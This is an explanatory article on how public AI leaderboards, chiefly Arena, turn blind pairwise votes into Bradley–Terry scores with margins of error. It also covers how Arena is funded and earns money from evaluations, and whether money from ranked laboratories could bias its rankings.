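# How Public AI Leaderboards Make Money and What Their Rankings Measure

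## How votes become a ranking

A public leaderboard is a web page that ranks AI models by quality or popularity. Most of the entries are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Laboratories quote their positions when they release a model, and buyers and investors consult the lists when they choose between companies. Some leaderboards rank models by the votes of users, who compare answers and pick the better one. Others use tests that the operator runs. The evaluation firm Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into its Intelligence Index. In the index's fifth version, knowledge work, coding, science and general reasoning each count for a quarter of the score, and 60% of the total rests on private test data or hidden answers, according to *刚刚，Gemini 4 Carbon 正式发布，哈基米重回世界第一* (2026), a launch report by the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿. Leaderboards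 can also rank models by usage. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many companies' models, orders them by how much text they process.

These methods can rank the same model very differently. In late October 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 57 on the Intelligence Index. The new leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 59, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Four weeks later, GPT-6 Astra was outside the top fifteen on Arena, the best-known leaderboard built on votes. Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena, before taking its present name in 2026. On 22 November 2026, its main board for text conversations ranked 427 models from 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

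### One battle

A visitor to Arena's website types a prompt, such as a request to shorten a cover letter. The site sends it to two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled only Model A and Model B. Arena calls this comparison a battle. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), who set out the method in *Chatbot Arena*, explain that they supplied no prompts because they wanted the variety of real questions. They asked visitors to compare answers because a crowd of strangers would not apply a common marking scheme. A visitor who cannot decide may continue the conversation with both models. To vote, the visitor clicks a button that picks A, picks B, declares a tie or rejects both answers ("both are bad"). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

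Arena counts votes towards the ranking only if the voter did not know which models were answering. Its *FAQ* describes another mode, in which users compare two named models of their choice, and Arena excludes those votes. Since March 2026 it has also turned 10% of ordinary one-model chats into battles between two randomly drawn models, and it has counted these votes since 12 May.

The vote on the cover letter then goes through several filters, which Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes. When many visitors send the same prompt, Arena keeps only a limited number of the conversations, which removes about 10% of all votes. A language model flags conversations in which the visitor tried to make the models reveal their identity, and these account for less than 4%. Since September 2025 Arena has also discarded votes from people whose voting pattern is statistically abnormal. Arena uses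 the remaining votes to calculate one number for each model, the Arena score. A new model joins the public list once it has at least 1,000 votes and its score has settled, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*.

### From votes to scores

The calculation rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a record of wins and losses between pairs into one strength number per competitor. If model i has score s_i and model j has score s_j, the chance that i beats j is

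P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_j − s_i)/400))

The 400 comes from chess ratings and only sets the size of a point. Two models with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of 11 points gives the higher-rated model a 52% chance of winning, a lead of 40 points 56%, and a lead of 100 points 64%. On the board of 22 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had 1,527 points and the runner-up, Gemini 4 Argon, had 1,520, so Carbon should win about 51 out of 100 battles between them. Carbon should win about 78 out of 100 against Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points.

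The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 500 points to every model's score would not change any predictions, so a score of 1,527 is meaningful only relative to the other scores on the same board.

A computer searches for the scores that would make the actual votes most probable, a method called maximum likelihood. With those scores, each model's predicted number of wins against the opponents it met equals its actual number of wins. A tie counts as half a win and half a loss.

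Counting each model's share of wins would be simpler, but that share depends on the opponents. Suppose model X meets only a weak model and wins 64% of its battles, while model Y meets only a strong one and wins 43%. By share of wins, X is far ahead. Suppose also that the strong model beats the weak one 76% of the time, which the formula converts into a lead of 200 points. X's 64% places it 100 points above the weak model. Y's 43% places it 50 points below the strong model, and therefore 150 above the weak one. Y is rated 50 points higher than X, although the two have never met. This matters for Arena because Chiang and colleagues concentrated battles on pairs of similar strength, where the outcome was least certain, so even the best model wins only a little more than half the time.

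Arena first used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight than old ones. That suits chess players, who improve and decline. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a December update from the research group that then ran the site, explains the switch to the Bradley–Terry fit. The group had the full history of battles, and most of the models did not change between them, so the order of the votes did not need to matter. That fit uses all the votes at once, and it gave steadier scores with better estimates of their uncertainty.

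### How many votes a ranking needs

An Arena score is an estimate that becomes more precise with more votes. If a model faces only equally strong opponents whose scores are already known, it has a 50% chance of winning each battle. After n battles, its share of wins has a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the true value) of 50/√n percentage points. Near an even match, one point of score changes the chance of winning by about 0.144 percentage points, so the standard error of the score is about 347/√n points. About 95% of estimates fall within two standard errors of the true value.

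| Votes | Standard error (points) | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | ±22 |
| 3,000 | 6 | ±12 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | ±7 |
| 40,000 | 1.7 | ±3.4 |

Halving the error takes four times as many votes, so small leads take many votes to confirm. It would take roughly 9,500 direct battles between Carbon and Argon to distinguish Carbon's 7-point lead from chance with 95% confidence. On the same day, Carbon led the board for software and IT prompts by a single point (Arena, 2026), which would take about 460,000 battles to confirm at the same confidence level.

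The rule describes a best case. Lopsided battles carry less information than even ones because an expected win barely changes the estimate. The opponents' scores are also uncertain. Arena gives extra weight to battles that involve rarely shown models. Since it introduced the current form of this weighting in July 2025, its margins of error have been wider and more models have tied.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical audit of Arena by researchers at the AI company Cohere and several universities, shows that chance alone can separate identical models in the ranking. In March 2025 the researchers entered two copies of one Cohere model without telling Arena that they were the same. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, each with a margin of about 20 points. The margins overlapped, so the difference was consistent with chance, but four other models scored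 between the two copies, which put one five places above the other.

To address this problem, Arena prints a range of ranks beside each model's position. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose entire margin of error lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose margin reaches above the bottom of its own. Two models whose ranges overlap count as tied, but Arena still orders the list by single positions, which have no ties.

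### What the method assumes

The margins of error account only for chance in which votes came in, not for the possibility that the votes were the wrong kind of evidence. To treat the votes as valid evidence, the Bradley–Terry calculation relies on conditions that Arena can only partly control.

A model's record should be a representative sample of the battles it could have had. A provider (the company or laboratory behind a ranked model) breaks this condition if it publishes only the best of several results. Arena gives less weight to battles between models that meet often, and it maintains that this keeps scores unbiased however often each model appears. This corrects for how often models meet, but it cannot make the voters or their prompts typical of other people and their prompts. When Arena began to count battles taken from ordinary chats, it noted that these prompts were longer, harder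 and more often about coding, and it expected scores to shift slightly. It also found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its own company had produced the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added terms to the calculation to account for both effects.

Conditions also have to stay stable, because the fit treats old and new votes alike. In 2023, after OpenAI replaced the March version of GPT-4 with a June version, LMSYS scored the two separately and found that March had 1,201 points and June 1,152. Voters might have preferred the older version. But the crowd or its prompts might also have changed over the summer, and the March version, which the site had dropped, had never faced the models that arrived later. LMSYS brought the March version back to check, and after 1,000 new votes it was still doing well.

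A much larger test of the voters came in November 2026. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. People became harder to please. In fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, and it also rose for individual voters judging the same pair again. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This supports the ranking, which depends on who wins, though the study doesn't cover the longer and harder conversations that Arena has added since August 2024. It also shows that a rise in complaints doesn't prove a model got worse.

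Finally, the comparisons must form a connected network. X and Y could be compared above only because their opponents had battled each other. If a group of models battled only among themselves, the votes could rank them against each other but not against the rest. Arena therefore still counts battles against models it has removed from the list, because those battles link the models that remain.

Comparisons through third parties also assume that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Three models that each beat the next in a circle, perhaps because one is good at code, one at poetry and one at advice, have no correct order, but the calculation ranks them anyway. Chiang and colleagues point out that their margins stay valid even when the formula does not fit the real win rates exactly. However, those are margins around the best-fitting scores, which may still predict the result of a particular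 pairing badly.

### From Berkeley project to company

LMSYS, a research collective that began at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023. A week later, *Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Sheng et al., 2023) reported the first ranking, based on 4,700 votes on nine openly available models. LMSYS's own model, Vicuna, came first, 87 points ahead of the next model. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users on more than 50 models, and the organisers were working with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to add new ones.

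The leaderboard moved to its own website in September 2024. LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024) presented the move as a way to make it more independent. In April 2025 the founders formed a company, Arena Intelligence Inc., and SiliconANGLE's *AI evaluation platform LMArena is becoming a real startup* (2025) reported their promise that no corporation would influence the rankings. A month later the company announced $100 million from investors. It earns money by selling evaluations to customers, including the laboratories it ranks.

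Those laboratories now use the leaderboards in their launches. Google's own figures for Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 included its first place on the Intelligence Index. On Arena, a provider can test a model under a code name before release, and Arena can then publish the score at launch, marked as preliminary until enough new votes come in. 杨 (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took first place on the text board in late September with 1,509 points, Gemini 4 Argon passed it four days later with 1,525, and Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on 29 October with 1,528.

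Argon's 16-point lead over Opus 5.5 meant it had a 52% chance of winning a battle between the two. In mid-November, *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the board by the Chinese outlet IT之家, said in its headline that Carbon had stormed to the top. The article gave Carbon 1,526 points and Argon 1,522, and called them joint first because the four-point gap was within the margin of error.

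## Who pays for public leaderboards

Arena lets visitors use AI models and read its ranking for free, and it does not sell places on the list. Someone still has to pay for the staff, the servers and the millions of answers that the models write. Any leaderboard's funding can be described by what the operator gives away, what it sells, who buys it, and what the buyer gains from the ranking.

Leaderboard operators fund themselves in very different ways. OpenRouter earns its money by selling access to models, and its usage ranking is a by-product of those sales. Some nonprofit groups sell little or nothing and depend on donors. Arena had nothing to sell when it started. It now sells evaluations, mostly to the kind of company it ranks, and keeps the ranking free.

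### Living on gifts

Arena earned nothing for about its first two and a half years, according to *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Gifts kept it going, including money that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) gave LMSYS in December 2023 through its programme for open-source AI projects. Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023), in *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants*, described the payments as grants, not investments, so a16z received no shares in return.

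Sequoia Capital, another venture firm, chose the Arena team for its open-source fellowship in 2024. Sequoia partners Balkansky and Reeder wrote in *Building the Future* that the fellowship had no conditions and that recipients were not expected to start a business. Sequoia did have a reason to give, because it supported projects that many companies depended on, including companies in which it had invested.

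At least one donor also had models on the leaderboard. SiliconANGLE reported that by April 2025 Arena's backers included a16z, the cloud company Together, and Kaggle, a data science website that Google owns. LMSYS lists Google Cloud and the chipmaker NVIDIA among its donors, and it accepts computing hardware as well as cash. That list covers all of LMSYS's projects, so these gifts did not necessarily go to the leaderboard.

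a16z soon offered more than a grant. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's co-founder and chief executive, told the story on a podcast, Latent Space's *[State of Evals] LMArena’s $1.7B Vision* (2026). Anjney Midha, a partner at a16z, found the team at Berkeley, set up a legal entity for it, supplied resources and served as its first chief executive. He did this before the founders had committed themselves to a business, and they could have walked away and left him with nothing. The founders also considered staying an academic project or becoming a nonprofit. Angelopoulos said they decided against both because neither would have brought in enough money to run the site at the scale they wanted.

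### Investors before customers

When Arena's founders announced the company in April 2025, they wrote on its blog that they had not fully worked out the business model. They also wrote that AI companies wanted neutral evaluation services to help them develop models faster, so from the beginning they planned to sell to the companies on the leaderboard, as well as to other businesses that depend on AI.

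A month later Arena raised $100 million in seed funding, a new company's first large investment. SiliconANGLE's *LMArena raises $100M at $600M valuation to expand AI benchmarking platform* (2025) called it one of the largest seed rounds in AI to date. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) and UC Investments, which manages the University of California's money, led the round.

Arena still had no sales, so the investors were investing in what it might sell later. In Arena's announcement, Bucky Moore of Lightspeed Venture Partners, one of the investors, called the site's record of how models perform with real users "one of the most valuable data assets in AI" and said that leading laboratories already used it to improve their products. In the same announcement, the company promised to test every model fairly and consistently and to put its users' trust ahead of commercial success.

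### What Arena sells

Arena launched its first paid product, AI Evaluations, on 16 September 2025. A customer pays Arena to gather and analyse Arena users' judgements of the customer's models. The launch post, *AI Evaluations*, described a service that includes an in-depth evaluation, samples of the feedback so that the customer can check the results, and an agreed delivery date. The post gave no prices, but Arena promised flexible terms for nonprofits and for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

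Arena began testing models for providers in March 2024, eighteen months before it launched its commercial evaluation product. Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI were among the companies that took part, and Arena reported no revenue from the testing during that period.

A laboratory might use the service when it has a new version of a chatbot and wants to know whether people prefer it to the current one. Arena tests the unreleased version under a code name. Its policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), is to report the result privately to the laboratory. Arena also shares data from the conversations, after using software to remove personal details, so the laboratory can see what people asked for and where its model lost. Hired testers could compare the same two versions, but they would usually be working through an assignment, while Arena's visitors ask their own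 questions.

Some laboratories value the publicity as well. Google tested an image model on Arena in 2025 under the code name Nano Banana, and the model drew worldwide attention. Angelopoulos and his interviewer credited it with moving Google's market value by billions of dollars, though they offered no evidence for the amount. Later in the interview, Angelopoulos was asked how Arena could work with Cognition, which sells an AI programming agent called Devin. He suggested putting Devin on the site, saying that some people had been dismissing it and Arena could show them that it was one of the best in the world at its job. He was describing a possible partnership and not a sale, but his suggestion shows why a company might want to appear on the leaderboard even if it learned nothing new about its product.

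Businesses that use AI have another reason to buy evaluations, because they need to know which model suits their own work. Arena's January 2026 funding announcement, *Fueling the World’s Most Trusted AI Evaluation Platform*, named them as a source of demand alongside the laboratories. The venture firm Felicis, which has invested in Arena since the seed round, wrote that the world's leading model developers were already using the product.

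At the launch, Arena promised to evaluate all models by the same method whether or not their makers were customers, reserve a sizeable part of its battles for publicly available and open models, and keep the leaderboard free to read. Angelopoulos said in the interview that a provider cannot pay to get on or off the public leaderboard. The policy supports his claim about removal. Once Arena starts testing a released model, it cannot pause or stop the test, and it publishes the score at the end, but providers can withdraw unreleased models.

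### How to read the revenue figures

Arena's sales grew quickly after the launch, and its valuation grew with them.

| Date | Money raised | Valuation | Annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | None |
| December 2025 | – | – | $30 million |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | – |
| June 2026 | – | – | $100 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | More than $100 million |

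The January valuation includes the $150 million raised in that round, according to *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), a notice from Cooley, the law firm that advised Arena. Investors therefore valued the existing business at $1.55 billion, about 52 times its annualized revenue. Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures led the October round, according to HedgeCo.Net's *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena has raised $450 million across the three rounds.

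Annualized revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a year, usually one month's sales multiplied by twelve. The $30 million figure for December 2025 means that Arena was selling about $2.5 million of evaluations a month, not that customers had paid $30 million. Felicis wrote in its investment announcement that Arena was on track to exceed $25 million in revenue by the end of 2025. That must be an annualized figure too, because the product had existed for only three and a half months by then. Even if every month had been as good as December, Arena would have sold less than $9 million of evaluations.

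The same caution applies to the $100 million that Arena reported in June 2026, which corresponds to about $8.3 million a month. If sales rose in a straight line from December, Arena sold roughly $35 million of evaluations in the first half of the year. That is still very fast growth for a nine-month-old product.

Arena described the June figure as annual recurring revenue (ARR), a term investors usually apply to subscriptions, where most of next year's income is already under contract. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported that Angelopoulos had acknowledged that Arena differs because its customers pay for what they use. Its revenue rises with the number of evaluations, battles, votes and prompts a customer orders, as Sacra explains, and so depends on how actively laboratories are testing and releasing models.

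Suppose a laboratory orders tests of twelve versions of a model in the month before a launch and two versions a month afterwards. If it pays the same amount for each test, its monthly bill falls by five sixths, even if it is still satisfied with the service. A subscription would bring in the same amount every month. Multiplying the bill for the month before the launch by twelve would greatly overstate what the laboratory pays in a year. These swings would partly cancel out across many customers on different schedules, but only a limited number of companies develop leading models, and they often release them within weeks of each other.

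Because Arena charges by volume, it earns more when providers test more versions. This gives it a financial interest in private testing, which critics say lets large companies choose their best scores.

By October the company described its annualized revenue as more than $100 million. It had already reached that level in June, so it is hard to tell how much revenue grew over the summer. Its valuation rose from $1.7 billion to $3.1 billion partly because investors expect that Arena can sell more than vote-based rankings. Alongside the October funding it released an Alignment Index, meant to measure how far AI departs from human values in real use, and it has begun to measure factual accuracy and agent performance.

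### What the free leaderboard costs

Each battle requires two answers, and Arena pays for both. Angelopoulos said in the interview that most of the spending from the seed round went on inference, the computing needed to produce models' answers, followed by hiring. Arena buys the answers at a discount, which he said is the standard one for business customers. A special discount would have amounted to a donation from a company on the leaderboard. Arena buys answers from some of the same laboratories that buy evaluations from it.

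In late 2025 the site handled tens of millions of conversations a month. If it handled 50 million, each with two answers of about 500 words at one cent per answer, the answers would cost $1 million a month, compared with sales of $2.5 million in December. The actual cost could be several times higher or lower, because some conversations involve only one model, others run to many turns, and models vary widely in price. Agents cost more because they may call a model many times to finish one task. Arena introduced an Agent Mode in spring 2026, and by June users were sending it 5 million requests and replies a month, according to Sacra.

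By June 2026 the site had recorded about 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, or one vote for every eight or nine conversations. At the assumed prices, Arena would spend about 17 cents on answers for each vote. A worker paid $30 an hour who spends three minutes comparing two answers costs $1.50. Arena can collect judgements for less because its voters are unpaid. They come for free access to models that they might otherwise have to pay for.

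Angelopoulos calls the public leaderboard both "a charity" and "a loss leader", a product sold below cost to bring in customers who will buy other things. The second description fits Arena's finances better. The free site attracts the visitors whose votes Arena analyses for customers, and its ranking makes the company known to the laboratories that buy evaluations. Monthly visitors doubled from 5 million in January 2026 to 10 million in June, which increased both the supply of votes and the cost of answers. The leaderboard may also be a public service, as Angelopoulos intends, but without it Arena would lose much of what it sells.

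### Rivals for the same budgets

Arena competes mainly with companies that supply human feedback to AI laboratories. After training a model on large amounts of text, a laboratory refines it with examples and judgements from people, a stage called post-training. Angelopoulos told reporters that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which recruit people to provide this feedback. Scale pays its workers by the task and Mercor by the hour.

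These budgets are much larger than Arena's sales. The Next Web reported that Mercor's annualized revenue passed $1 billion in early 2026. Annualized revenue at Handshake, a recruitment platform that also supplies people for AI training, rose from $550 million in January to nearly $1 billion in April. Arena's $100 million is about a tenth of either company's revenue.

Scale AI began competing with Arena in September 2025, six days after Arena launched AI Evaluations. Its leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, is based on votes by people in more than 100 countries. A product manager told Bloomberg (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025) that these voters are unpaid and get free access to models that would cost hundreds of dollars a month. Scale can run the leaderboard as advertising for its main business, selling training data to laboratories. It also has a possible conflict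 of interest, because Meta, whose models appear on AI leaderboards, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025.

To attract voters, Yupp offered free answers and credits for feedback, which voters could turn into small cash payments. It hoped to sell the resulting data to model developers. The company raised $33 million from a16z's cryptocurrency fund and shut down in March 2026. It may have closed partly because its voters cost more than Arena's, or because it started later and had a smaller audience. One failed start-up is weak evidence that paying voters cannot work, especially since Mercor and Scale earn large sums by paying people to judge models.

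Arena still has competitors after Yupp's closure. Scale has a voting leaderboard, and Design Arena ranks models by people's preferences among the websites and images they produce. The Next Web concluded that the closure left Arena without a direct competitor, which is true only if a competitor must be a start-up built around general votes on chatbots. Sacra's *Design Arena private evaluation services* describes Design Arena's business as custom research for a handful of model teams. Each contract can be large, so the company needs few customers, but losing one would hurt. Arena is less exposed to such a loss, though it too depends heavily on the laboratories.

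### Leaderboards that help to sell something else

Artificial Analysis publishes its Intelligence Index for free and sells subscriptions and advice, mainly to companies deciding which AI to buy. Angelopoulos described the firm in the interview as a team of consultants. His host said its founders wanted it to become the Gartner of AI, after the research firm that advises companies on buying technology. Readers of the free index learn to trust the firm's judgement, and some of their employers then pay for more detail, so part of the firm's income comes from people who rely on its rankings. The firm is not fully separate from the AI companies whose models and services it may rank, because it also runs private tests for them.

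Artificial Analysis can also control its costs more easily than Arena, whose costs grow with every conversation. Artificial Analysis runs a fixed set of tests on each new model, so it spends a lot when a model comes out and little afterwards, however many people read the results.

OpenRouter charges developers for the requests it forwards, passes most of the money to the companies that run the models and keeps a fee. It uses its records of this traffic to rank the models at almost no extra cost. Customers pay to use the models, but the ranking helps them choose and gives OpenRouter publicity. OpenRouter earns more when customers spend more, whichever model they choose. A provider can still raise its position by offering a model for free for a few weeks, which attracts traffic.

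Cognition, which makes the AI agent Devin, has a coding benchmark called FrontierCode that grades AI-written changes by whether a software project's maintainers would accept them. The benchmark is free to read. Customers pay for Devin, and Cognition's income does not depend on selling leaderboard places or evaluations. The company gains if the results make its products look good or persuade programmers that it understands how to judge code. It also decides which abilities the benchmark tests, and has a commercial reason to favour those Devin already has.

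### Grants and shared investors

Other operators depend on money that does not have to earn a return. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI progress, relies largely on philanthropic grants. It also does commissioned work, and OpenAI paid for the creation of Epoch's mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that tests models on visual puzzles, rewards people who make progress on its tests. Companies give participating teams compute credits, model access, software and grants, according to ARC Prize's *Community Partners*.

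This is roughly how Arena operated until 2025. Grants can fund a set of puzzles that each new model attempts once, but they are less suited to a site that pays for tens of millions of conversations a month. Angelopoulos's claim that a nonprofit could not have raised enough money is therefore plausible for the site he wanted to build. That doesn't mean every good leaderboard has to become a company. One with fewer voters could still have ranked the main models, though with wider margins of error or fewer models on the list.

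Several of these projects share investors and donors. The venture firm a16z, for example, has put money into rankings based on votes, usage and tests. It helped to start Arena and co-led its seed round, backed Yupp through its cryptocurrency fund, and invested in OpenRouter. a16z's *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* also lists grants to Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize and to the researchers behind SWE-bench, a test that uses real software problems.

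Some of Arena's owners have also invested in the companies it ranks. Khosla Ventures, which co-led the October round with Lightspeed, was an early investor in OpenAI. Lightspeed led a large investment in Anthropic in 2025. Unlike a paying customer, an investor in Arena gains from its success whichever company ranks first. But an investor that also owns part of a ranked company may gain when that company does well, and this could matter more if the stake is large.

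The table below groups the operators by who pays. The last column contains inferences from each business model about where pressure could arise, not proven distortions.

| Operator | Who pays | What they pay for | Likely pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | AI laboratories and businesses that use AI; investors | Evaluations, priced by volume | Keep the laboratories that order the most tests, and encourage more testing |
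| Design Arena | A few model teams | Custom private evaluations | Avoid losing any one customer |
| Scale AI | AI laboratories; Meta as part-owner | Training data | Avoid embarrassing customers or an owner |
| Yupp (closed March 2026) | Investors | Growth, in the hope of selling feedback data | Attract people who vote for the reward |
| Artificial Analysis | Businesses choosing AI; AI companies | Subscriptions, advice and private tests | Please clients whose products it ranks |
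| OpenRouter | Developers | Access to many companies' models | Promote models that increase spending |
| Cognition | Software teams | Devin, its programming agent | Test what its own products do well |
| Epoch AI | Philanthropic donors; companies that commission work | Research and benchmarks | Choose topics that funders care about |
| ARC Prize | Donors and partner companies | Puzzles, prizes and support for researchers | Keep partners and public interest |

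## Whether money from ranked companies biases a ranking

A conflict of interest arises when someone who owes the public an impartial judgement also stands to gain from a particular result. A rater with a strong incentive to cheat may still be honest. People arguing about Arena use the term for five arrangements: providers paying for a place on the list, providers paying for information, Arena's need for access to providers' models, investors owning stakes in both Arena and providers, and Arena's freedom to set its own method. A rule against one of these may not address the others.

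### Five kinds of conflict

If a laboratory could pay Arena to delete a new model's bad score or add ten points to it, the ranking would be useless as evidence. Arena's ban on paying to join or leave the list is meant to prevent this.

The same laboratory can instead buy information by paying Arena to test its next version. It reads a sample of the conversations and retrains the model. Arena treats the new version like any other, and its score rises because more visitors vote for it. Correcting mistakes in the answers also benefits people who never visit Arena, but if the laboratory only learned what Arena's visitors like to see, the score has risen by more than the model has improved.

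Arena also needs the laboratories' cooperation. It can offer visitors unreleased models under code names only if providers supply them. Angelopoulos told Latent Space that the number of users jumped when Google tested one such model, Nano Banana, on the site. A provider that resented its ranking could keep its next model off Arena or offer it to a rival. Arena would face that risk even if it charged nothing for evaluations.

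Shared investors can create a conflict even when neither Arena nor the laboratory pays the other.

Arena decides which models to list, how often to show each one, which votes to discard and how to weight the rest. It would have to make these choices even if nobody offered it anything. Because voters do not know whose answers they are reading, anyone who wanted Arena to favour a laboratory would have to influence these choices rather than the votes.

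### Who owns Arena

No leading AI laboratory is among the investors that Arena has named. Most are venture capital firms, and one is the University of California's investment office. The list may be incomplete, because LMArena ended its list of seed investors with "and others" and private companies do not have to publish their shareholders. Arena's October 2026 round also included two corporate funds, Salesforce Ventures and Dell Technologies Capital, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B*. Salesforce and Dell both sell AI products, and Salesforce has invested in Anthropic, but neither is a leading developer of chatbot models.

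The known overlap is in investors and founders. Besides Khosla's investment in OpenAI and Lightspeed's in Anthropic, a16z led a funding round for the French laboratory Mistral in 2023. The Next Web noted that Ion Stoica, a co-founder of Arena, also co-founded the data company Databricks. Arena ranked DBRX, a language model that Databricks released in 2024.

These overlaps could give investors a large incentive to favor a laboratory in the rankings, because laboratories are worth much more than Arena. Suppose a fund owns 5% of Arena and 1% of a laboratory valued at $500 billion. At Arena's October valuation, the first stake is worth $155 million and the second $5 billion. A 4% rise in the laboratory's value would earn the fund more than its stake in Arena is worth. But the fund would have to persuade Arena's managers, whose shares are in Arena, to favor the laboratory.

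### The argument for bias

The case against Arena rests on four premises:

1. Large providers supply much of its revenue.
2. Arena has discretion over how it produces the ranking.
3. It could use that discretion to favour large providers.
4. Outsiders could not tell if it did.

If all four are true, Arena has a motive and an opportunity to favour large providers, with little risk of discovery. That would justify suspicion but would not show that any score is wrong.

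Arena's defence is that its rules are meant to prevent anyone from paying for a listing, a removal or a better score. The rules still leave one way to escape a bad score on a released model, because Arena takes a model off the leaderboard if the public loses access to it within 30 days of its launch. To use this rule, a provider would have to withdraw the model from its own customers too, which few companies would do to hide a ranking. The ban on buying places therefore looks sound, but it does not cover the other four arrangements, so the premises still need testing.

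Arena does not publish its customers' names or spending. Sacra's *Arena Early Revenue from Labs and Enterprises* infers from the speed of Arena's growth that early sales came from a few large contracts with leading laboratories and big companies. Angelopoulos said that Arena partners with all the major laboratories. The first premise is therefore probably true, but Arena's largest customers are rivals for first place, and each has staff who study Arena's results closely. If Arena favoured Google, it would risk losing OpenAI's business. It would be safer for Arena to favour large providers as a group over small companies, universities and makers of open-weight models, which buy less.

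Arena makes many choices in what Angelopoulos described as taking millions of votes and turning them into a number. In its policy of 30 April 2026, Arena wrote that public models typically have equal chances of appearing in a battle, with adjustments for integrity and user experience, such as showing new or leading models more often. It also let a provider choose the system prompt for its public model, which is the set of standing instructions the model receives before the user's question. An undated version, which also covers Agent Mode and so is probably later, includes the adjustments but omits the example and does not mention system prompts. It also limits the list to "first-party foundation models", a phrase that could exclude models adapted from another company's work. Some of these decisions could affect which companies do well, but each change may have a good reason, and none shows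 that Arena favoured anyone.

The third premise is harder to settle. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denied that large laboratories got special treatment. It said that any provider could test as many unreleased models as it liked, provided LMArena had the capacity. It also said that LMArena had helped Cohere, whose researchers led the critical audit, to test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. That is good evidence against a secret list of favoured companies, but LMArena decides how to share out its capacity, and an equal right to test many versions is worth more to a laboratory that can afford to build them. Cohere also has an interest in the dispute, since LMArena ranks its models.

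The audit also appeared five months before Arena's first paid product, so the private testing and uneven treatment it described cannot have been a reward for buying evaluations. The founders did already plan to sell to laboratories, but Arena's need for good models is a simpler explanation. Arena replied that it shows the best models more often because this makes the site better for users, and that the biggest laboratories often have several of them. If so, a leaderboard can treat large companies differently before they pay it anything.

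### What outsiders can check

Arena has published the code that calculates its scores, along with some of its data, and says anyone can use them to audit the leaderboard. But between its seed round and January 2026, the company collected 50 million votes and released 145,000 battles, or about 0.3% (LMArena, 2026).

An outsider can run the code on the released battles and check whether the results resemble the official scores. But if all 145,000 battles came from the text board and covered 400 models evenly, each model would appear in 725 battles, and its score would have a 95% margin of error of about ±26 points. A ten-point boost from favouritism would be too small to detect. The sample also contains only accepted votes from battles Arena chose to release, so it cannot show whether the filters treated some companies' votes differently.

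Arena withholds full conversation logs for privacy and methodological reasons. Privacy is a serious reason, because people type personal matters into chatbots, but it would not prevent Arena from publishing every vote as a list of model pairs and outcomes, without the text. Outsiders could then recalculate the scores, though the list might reveal how unreleased models performed.

Outsiders can still check for bias. Any provider could repeat the Cohere researchers' test with two copies of one model, and could compare its record on Arena with the results of its own blind tests. Together, these checks would probably reveal a large bias toward one company but miss a small bias toward many.

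Arena also has a reputation to protect. In *Investing in LMArena*, Midha (2025) listed "maintaining neutrality under commercial pressure" among the company's substantial challenges. TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) summarises the company's argument that selling a better rank, even for nine figures, would destroy the company's value.

A rough calculation supports this. Suppose the discovery of a secret payment would halve Arena's $3.1 billion valuation, a loss of $1.55 billion. A $10 million bribe would be worth taking only if the chance of discovery were below 0.65%, and a $100 million bribe only if it were below 6.5%. The real chance would be much higher, because a sale would leave a record of the payment and several people would know about it. Arena could also favour a customer subtly, by showing its models slightly more often or choosing a filter that happened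 to suit them. This would be harder to discover and would do less damage if discovered, since there would be no payment to trace and there might be an innocent explanation. Reputation therefore protects much better against selling places than against a habit of resolving close decisions in customers' favour.

### The precedent of credit ratings

Credit rating agencies have faced the same problem. They grade bonds, which are loans that investors can buy and sell, by how likely the borrower is to repay. Until around 1970, investors paid the agencies for their grades. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Under this issuer-pays arrangement, anyone can read the grade, but the issuer, which wants a good grade, pays for it.

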